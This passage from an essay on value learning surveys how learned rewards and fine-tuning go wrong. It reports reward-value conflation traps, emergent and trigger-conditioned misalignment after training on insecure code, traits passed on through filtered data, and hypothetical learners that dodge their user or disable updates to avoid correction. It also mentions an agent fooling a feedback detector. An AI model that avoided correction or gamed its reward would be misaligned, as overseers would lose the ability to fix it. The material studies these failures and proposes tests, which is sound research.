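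Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction by making the two tasks more alike. When the model had to write two-word summaries, online training improved on offline training by only about 1 point. Online training gave no improvement when the reward measured how closely a summary's words matched those of a particular human-written summary. Scoring then required knowing that human-written summary, and anyone who knew it could write it out.

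They also found that a reward model much smaller than the language model chose between summaries nearly as well as one of equal size. This supports the idea that judging summaries is relatively simple.

The two-word result is better evidence than the word-matching test, in which a reward model had no access to the human-written summary of a new post, so its scores may have been too inaccurate to help. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others. Their theory also predicts that the advantage will disappear with enough data, but it stayed roughly constant over the amounts they tried.

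#### Whether the advantage lasts

Other experiments suggest that the size of the advantage depends on the model and the method. *Aletheia* (2026) compared DPO with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, for training models that judge computer code. On a best-of-N test, GRPO's lead fell from 23.27 points for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 6.65 points for models with 14 billion. An intermediate method, which collected a batch of replies and made several updates from it, did no better than DPO on this test and used 4.4 times as much compute at the largest size.

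*Humanline* (2025) found that modified offline versions of DPO, GRPO and a related method could match their online versions, though not with every offline dataset. The offline version of GRPO trained more than six times faster. The offline data came from other models but otherwise resembled the online data, so the experiment mainly tested whether a model has to learn from its own samples, and is weaker evidence about whether developers should train a separate reward model. Swamy and colleagues had themselves argued that samples from the current model aren't strictly necessary once a good reward is available.

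They expect learning a reward first to help more when models have to plan over many steps, as agents do, but they did not test this. If they are right, developers will have a practical reason to let systems do more of the planning and rely less on demonstrators and overseers who have thought about each step in advance.

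## How narrowly learned values go wrong, and how to check for it

A system that does more of its own planning has more opportunities to act on a wrong idea of what its user wants. Christiano expected act-based agents to cope with such errors. In an essay on Arbital, he argued that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough for a system to recognise that killing its user is something the user would not approve of, would not do, and would not want as a step towards anything they are working on.

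### Whether a roughly right model is good enough

Christiano suggested that a system's interpretation of a person's preferences only has to be roughly right. A huge range of interpretations are close enough that the system will ask the user what to do and won't manipulate them. The user can then correct its other mistakes. If the scheduling assistant overestimates how much its user dislikes early meetings, it will suggest some odd times until the user tells it to stop.

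Christiano thought these systems were robust partly because of their limited foresight. If people can't see how an action would help them, the system doesn't take it. The user could spend days evaluating a decision that took the system seconds, or have someone they trust evaluate it. He meant this arrangement to last only until society had become perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable.

According to Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that a system that predicts people might form a general rule, such as "people take and approve of whatever maximises expected utility", and apply it with a notion of utility that differs from theirs. It might then kill its users, or do something else irreversible, because that action scores highest. Christiano replied that this would be an objectively bad prediction of what people do, and that it looks comically bad to a human. He left open how much that impression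 depends on our being humans predicting other humans. They therefore disagree about how hard it is for a system to notice that such a prediction is wrong, or at least uncertain.

Christiano's reply is most convincing for actions like killing the user, because almost everything people write and do is evidence against them. It is less convincing for mistakes that the training data don't cover, such as the midnight meeting with the client in Singapore. The assistant has no reason to doubt that offer, although the client can decline it. The crater argument seems to work only if errors are either obvious to the system or easy for people to undo.

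Ryan Carey's objection, mentioned earlier, was that a search for the highest score tends to find the places where a system's model is wrong. Suppose the assistant's model of its user badly overrates one email draft in a thousand, enough to put it ahead of every good draft. The chance of sending such a draft depends on how many the assistant compares:

| Drafts compared | Chance of sending an overrated one |
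| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Carey mentions quantilizing as an alternative. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the actions a person might take. If it picks from the top tenth, it is at most ten times as likely as the person to take any given action. An email the user would write once in a million times goes out at most once in 100,000, however high it scores.

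Engineers can check for this failure by gradually increasing the number of drafts the assistant compares and asking well-informed people to rate the ones it picks. If the predicted rating keeps rising while people's ratings level off or fall, the assistant has started picking drafts that the model overrates. A test on typical drafts would miss this, because the model may rate nearly all of them accurately.

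### When the learned reward pays for the means

A small error can do serious damage even without a wide search. Marklund and colleagues (AAAI 2026) constructed an example with only three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The mistake is the same as in the Tuesday appointment, where the reward function gives reward for something the user wanted only as a means.

- In the common state, the agent earns 0. If it chooses to move, it gets to the next state with a small probability ε at each step.
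- In the instrumental state, it earns −1. It can stay there or move on.
- In the terminal state, it earns a large reward M, and then returns to the common state.

For a scheduling assistant, the common state could be waiting for a request, the instrumental state pestering colleagues for replies, and the terminal state a successful meeting. Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/100. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps waiting, one step pestering people and one at the meeting. It earns 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, the best possible average.

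Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 1 instead of −1 for the instrumental state.

| Policy | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always move on | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stay in the instrumental state | 1 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward goes to the instrumental state and stays there, which is the worst possible result. The assistant pesters people forever and never holds the meeting, because after the meeting it would have to wait another hundred steps. This happens even though the learned reward ranks the three states sensibly, with the meeting worth twenty times as much as the pestering. A learned reward much closer to the truth would have the same effect, as long as the reward for the instrumental state was above about 0.2.

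#### How comparisons produce the error

Marklund and colleagues describe this mistake as conflating reward with value. The value of a state includes the rewards that a person expects to follow from it. They define a learned reward r̂ as conflated if, after a change of scale and zero point, it is a mixture of the true reward r and the value V of acting optimally from each state:

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV.

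Here c is positive, k is any constant, and β is the degree of conflation, from just above 0 to 1. In the example, if the common state has value 0, the instrumental state has value 18.6 and the terminal state 19.8. The instrumental state is unpleasant but almost as valuable as the meeting, because the meeting is one step away. Mixing in about 6 percent of the value is enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small β is, a large enough M and a small enough ε lead to the worst result.

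Ordinary comparison data can produce this mixture. When people choose between two unfinished courses of action, they presumably consider where each one leads. Marklund and colleagues model people as adding the rewards so far to the value of the final state, but the standard loss for comparisons assumes people consider only the rewards in the part they saw.

Suppose a judge compares two single steps from the same state. The reward for the starting state is the same in both, so the judge's choice depends only on the values of the two resulting states. The learner, however, models the choice as depending on the difference in their rewards. If there are unlimited comparisons of this kind and they link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. In the example, staying in the instrumental state then earns 18.6 per step and moving on earns about 0.38. The agent gets trapped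 whenever M is above about 1.01, so the real meeting doesn't have to be especially valuable.

Potential-based shaping also adds something like value to a reward, but it avoids this effect because it rewards changes in potential. An agent that stays in a high-potential state gains nothing from that potential, whereas under a conflated reward it would be rewarded again at every step.

The same numbers would be harmless in an agent that looked only one step ahead. From the instrumental state, it would compare 18.6 for staying with 19.8 for moving, and go to the meeting. The judge's answers already account for future outcomes, as approval ratings do in TAMER, and the error comes from adding them up as if they didn't. This supports treating such judgments as approval of the next action. Marklund and colleagues mention another way to use them, which Knox and colleagues studied in 2024. If the learned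 reward measures exactly how much worse each action is than the best available one, maximising it leaves the best policy unchanged. But when the learned reward was only approximately right, agents that maximised it performed badly in several tasks.

#### Where it is likely to happen

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable: it has highly rewarding states that the agent can't visit often, and it has states with high value but below-average reward that the agent can visit often.

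Their main theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a more general one to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. With longer comparisons, the standard method stops recovering value exactly, but they expect it to recover some mixture of reward and value.

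In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a learned reward. To finish a level, the agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key. It received learned reward for every step it spent at the top of the ladder, and finishing the level would have ended the game, so it stayed there indefinitely. Hand-written rewards can cause the same problem. In a 1998 experiment, an agent steering a bicycle received reward for getting closer to its destination, and it learned to circle the destination without arriving.

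Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward function learned from judgments of therapy transcripts would probably assign reward to the one-minute exercises. Since a cured patient leaves, the system could get more reward by repeating those exercises forever. In another of their examples, a user wants the system to shut down. If the learned function assigns reward to each step towards shutting down, the system has a reason to keep taking such steps and never finish.

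When this failure occurs, the agent keeps working and the learned reward rises, but the number of finished tasks stays flat. Short tests can hide it, because an agent that has just reached the instrumental state seems to be making progress. Engineers should therefore run the system for much longer than one task takes, and check whether it can get more reward per step by repeating part of the task than by finishing it. They can also remove the link between means and end. If the contract no longer lapses on Wednesday and the assistant knows this, but the learned reward still favours Tuesday, the assistant has learned to value the means as an end.

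### Goals that fit the training data

A learned goal can also be wrong in a way that nobody could notice during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation (Langosco et al., 2022). The system pursues a goal that improves its performance in training but differs from what people intended. For example, the assistant's learned goal, "nobody should have to move anything", led to the same choices in London as "avoid inconveniencing people".

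Learned rewards are ambiguous in a way that more data from London would not fix, so a useful test needs a case where the two goals lead to different behaviour. An engineer could list the features that always occurred together in training and then construct cases where one is present without the others, such as an empty calendar at midnight. If the assistant offers midnight, it has learned the stand-in. Choosing the right features to separate is hard because the number of possible stand-ins is practically unlimited.

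### Whether training in one domain stays there

Experiments with language models have shown that narrow value learning can't be relied on to limit the damage from such errors, though it might seem that an assistant that learns only about meetings should go wrong only about meetings. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security vulnerability and no comment or explanation. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new tasks.

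It also sometimes responded to ordinary questions unrelated to code by saying that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology or giving dangerous advice. On eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent. Another language model judged the answers and filtered out incoherent ones. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment. They distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and doesn't seem to serve any particular goal.

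Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. Another control used the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it, for example to teach a class. This also appeared to prevent the effect, which suggested that the original model had learned something about the intentions of an assistant that secretly gives people bad code.

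#### What causes it

Researchers still dispute the explanation. Betley and colleagues describe evidence from several groups that a shared feature inside the model drives many kinds of harmful behaviour. In one study, training on insecure code strengthened a feature that the researchers called a "toxic persona", which then became active on requests unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a base model that had no safety training, so safety training is not the whole cause. Other researchers emphasise the intentions that the data imply, or properties of the training process. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that these explanations make competing predictions. However, researchers have supported each one with different models and data, so nobody can yet compare them directly.

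Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules to see whether a model could learn a narrow task without the broader change. They found no strong runs that were better aligned on other questions while fitting the training data about as well. They also found that the model's internal activity shifted in similar directions on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. These results support the idea that the narrow skill and the broad change are hard to separate, though a failed search can't prove that no better solution exists.

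Training data can also make a model misaligned without containing visibly harmful content. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), researchers used a model trained on insecure code to generate sequences of numbers, then removed sequences that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They reported that training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned.

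#### Remedies that hide the problem

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that two remedies for emergent misalignment can make a model pass the usual tests while it still misbehaves when a prompt resembles the bad training data. The remedies are diluting the bad examples with good ones and training further on good examples. Earlier work had suggested that dilution would help, because one group found that insecure code had to make up at least 75 percent of the training examples to cause emergent misalignment. Further training on good examples had also seemed to reverse the effect.

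They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the eight questions in two ways. In the second version, they told the model to format its answer as a Python string, as if it were writing code.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, Python format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
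| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The trigger can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A developer who tested this model only with general questions would have missed the problem.

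Fine-tuning on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code also left misalignment that prompts resembling code could trigger. Inoculation prompting adds a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable. After this training, similar statements could trigger misalignment, even if they meant the opposite. Training the model on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version of the insecure code was also misaligned when test prompts mentioned education. This weakens the earlier evidence that a harmless reason for the code prevents misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues still consider the remedies useful because they often remove the misalignment that appears without a trigger and reduce the rest.

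Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, examined how easily a misaligned model recovers. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round could make the model misaligned again. They tested only one model on a few datasets, but their result is a good reason to check for superficial differences in the training data, such as answer length, before trusting a fix.

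#### How common it is

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets and tested them on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They used 3,202 test items and left out those from the same domain as the training data. Their measure is the increase in a behaviour as a share of the increase that was possible:

susceptibility = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

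For example, if a model deceives people in 20 percent of its answers before training and 60 percent afterwards, its susceptibility is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Average susceptibility ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, since its results on ability tests fell by 6.7 percentage points. Qwen's low score may reflect the researchers' training method, which changed the attention components in only 16 of the model's 64 layers.

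Larger models were not clearly more susceptible, and the two newest models were the least susceptible. Betley and colleagues had found the effect strongest in the most capable models they tested, so the relationship between capability and susceptibility is uncertain. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run.

A low average can hide a large change in one behaviour. Gemma-4-31B averaged 0.079 but scored 0.425 for deception. Some changes did not show up at all on the original eight questions. Across the eight models, training on insecure code led to a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the new measure.

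These studies suggest a procedure for anyone who has fine-tuned a model on a narrow task:

1. Ask the model the same questions before and after training, using subjects outside the training domain.
2. Train a second model on the same prompts with good answers, to find out how much of the change comes from the bad answers.
3. Repeat the questions with the format, topic and wording of the training data.
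4. Score different kinds of bad behaviour separately, and measure ability and coherence as well.

Step 3 is the easiest to leave out and, given the results with Python strings and fishing trips, probably the most important.

#### What this says about value learners

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on examples, which is behavioural cloning. The models learned to reproduce answers, and nobody inferred a reward function from those answers or used one to plan. The results therefore show that narrow training data can have broad effects on a general-purpose model, but not that a system which learns a user's goals in one domain will acquire bad goals in others.

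Emergent misalignment isn't possible for some value learners. The scheduling assistant's reward function has two weights, one for Tuesday and one for disturbing people. Wrong weights will produce bad appointments, but a function with no other inputs can't encode preferences about anything else, such as who should rule the world. The risk returns if an engineer builds the value learner by fine-tuning a large language model to predict what the user wants, because that model starts with broad knowledge of people and their motives. Domingues and colleagues also cite cases of emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning, so training on a reward isn't enough to prevent it.

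Most of the training data were also deliberately bad, and control models trained on good answers showed almost no effect. An assistant that learns from a reasonably conscientious user may therefore face little risk. But researchers have produced the effect with harmless-looking data, such as unusual aesthetic preferences, so skipping the tests because the examples look innocent would be rash.

Shah's definition requires good behaviour only within a domain, so a model that schedules well can count as a narrow value learner regardless of its answers about Nazis. But users will ask questions outside the domain, so the definition is a poor guide to whether the model is safe to release.

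### Learners that avoid being corrected

In the failures so far, learning finishes before the system acts. A long-lived assistant has to do both at once, so that it can ask questions and keep up with its user. Christiano's *IRL and VOI*, on Arbital, shows that this can go wrong even when the system is right about how uncertain it is. (The title stands for inverse reinforcement learning and value of information.)

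A robot has to deliver a parcel. Based on what it has seen, there is a 60 percent chance that the user wants the parcel at home and a 40 percent chance that they want it at the office. The robot finds the reward function that best explains the user's behaviour so far, then takes the action that maximises it. The best explanation is that the user wants the parcel at home, so the robot sets off for the user's home. One route passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, so if the user sees the robot going the wrong way, they can tell it to go to the office.

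A sensible robot would choose that route, but this robot's current reward function gives 1 for home and 0 for the office. If it meets the user, it has a 40 percent chance of ending up at the office. Meeting the user is therefore worth 0.6 to the robot and avoiding them is worth 1, so it will take any detour that reduces its reward by less than 0.4 to stay away from the restaurant.

Simple fixes don't work. A robot that ignores what the user says will keep going home however much they protest, and it will still take the detour if the user might switch it off. A robot that fails to predict that its goal may change has no reason to avoid the user, but also no reason to look for them. Christiano notes that such a robot could in some cases go round in circles without achieving anything.

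#### Two ways to make it ask

Christiano's first solution is for the robot to learn the user's preferences about the process as well as the result. Anyone could predict that the user would say no if asked whether the robot should avoid them. An approval-directed agent already works this way, because it evaluates the detour by how the user would rate it. An imitator does too, if the person it copies would have stopped to check. But a cloner may have few examples of checking to copy, because demonstrators often already know what they want.

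The second solution gives the robot a fixed goal, which is to do whatever the user really wants. The user's wish then becomes a fact about the world that the robot is still finding out. The robot judges each plan by everything it will have learned by the end, including what the user may say at the restaurant. The calculation reverses:

| Plan | Robot that maximises its current best guess | Robot that treats the user's wish as unknown |
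| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass the restaurant | 0.6 | 1 |
| Avoid the restaurant | 1, minus the cost of the detour | 0.6, minus the cost of the detour |

The second robot would give up as much as 0.4 to meet the user, the same amount the first would have given up to avoid them. If the calculation included only past observations, the robot would behave as badly as before.

Christiano thought both solutions were viable and at least one was necessary. He found the second more attractive in principle and fairly easy in simple domains. But a system in a complicated world can't calculate the probability of every possible set of preferences, and it would need a way to combine preferences when it remains unsure. The first solution is less principled but easier to use with limited memory and approximate reasoning.

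The second solution also depends on the robot being uncertain about the right things. If it were 99 percent sure of home, asking would be worth only 0.01, so it would rarely ask. This makes the earlier problem with systematic mistakes worse. With the user who never opened other people's calendars, extra data only made the assistant more confident in its mistake, so more data would also make the assistant less likely to ask.

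To test for this failure, an engineer needs cases designed so that the evidence supports more than one answer. The engineer can vary how uncertain the assistant should be, how much harm a wrong guess would do and how easy it is to ask. A good assistant asks more often as the uncertainty and potential harm increase. If it almost never asks, or asks about trivial things as often as important ones, it isn't using its uncertainty properly.

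#### The reason to block correction

Shah uses the example of a self-driving car to explain why a narrow learner needs continuing feedback. If the car had to get from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors, its designers would have to predict the weather, the friction of the road and every other car's movements. With sensors, the car only has to detect its errors and correct them. New information about what people want could likewise let an AI system correct its errors as circumstances change.

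The obvious way to provide it, continually updating an estimate of the reward function and using the latest estimate to choose each action, has the same flaw as the delivery robot, because the current estimate gives the system a reason to disable the updates. Suppose the scheduling assistant gets one point for each Tuesday meeting and expects to book 50 more. It also expects its user to say next week that Tuesdays no longer matter. By its current estimate, preventing that conversation could be worth up to 50 points. Shah describes such a system's preferences as inconsistent over time, because it treats each expected change in its reward as an obstacle.

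A commenter suggested several remedies besides the strong disapproval of tampering described earlier. In one, the engineer would build the system's model of the world to treat human feedback as a separate kind of event that the system's actions can't affect. The system would then have no reason to interfere with the feedback. But the model would be false, so the system might still affect the feedback by accident without detecting it.

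Another suggestion was to weight rewards by how certain the system is that they are correct. If the assistant is 60 percent certain that Tuesdays matter, each Tuesday meeting counts for 0.6. The assistant can earn more reward in future by letting the learning process continue until it is certain. Shah agreed that uncertainty can help. But the details would need care, because the assistant could also raise its certainty by asking leading questions or asking only the colleague who always says yes.

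Simpler safeguards may be enough for a scheduling assistant. Another commenter proposed that a system should restate an instruction, present its plan, check periodically that the person still wants the result, and report any new subgoals. Shah thought these were good features, especially for narrow systems. He was less sure how much a superhuman system should ask and how much it should work out for itself.

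Engineers can test for resistance to correction by giving the system two otherwise equal plans, only one of which leads to a meeting with its user, and varying whether the user can correct it. If the system switches to the other plan when correction becomes possible, it is avoiding correction. They should also give the system a way to delay or disable its updates, and check that its behaviour changes after it receives a correction. Passing these tests is weaker evidence for a capable system, which may recognise that it is being tested. In the apple-collecting experiment, an agent learned to move the feedback blocks too slowly for the detector to register.

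Even a system that accepts corrections can receive a wrong one. Shah notes that the car's designers know where Los Angeles is, whereas people often don't know exactly what they want. If the assistant asks whether Tuesday still matters, the user may say yes out of habit. To check the answer, an engineer has to ask again after the meeting, when the user can say whether they are glad it took place.
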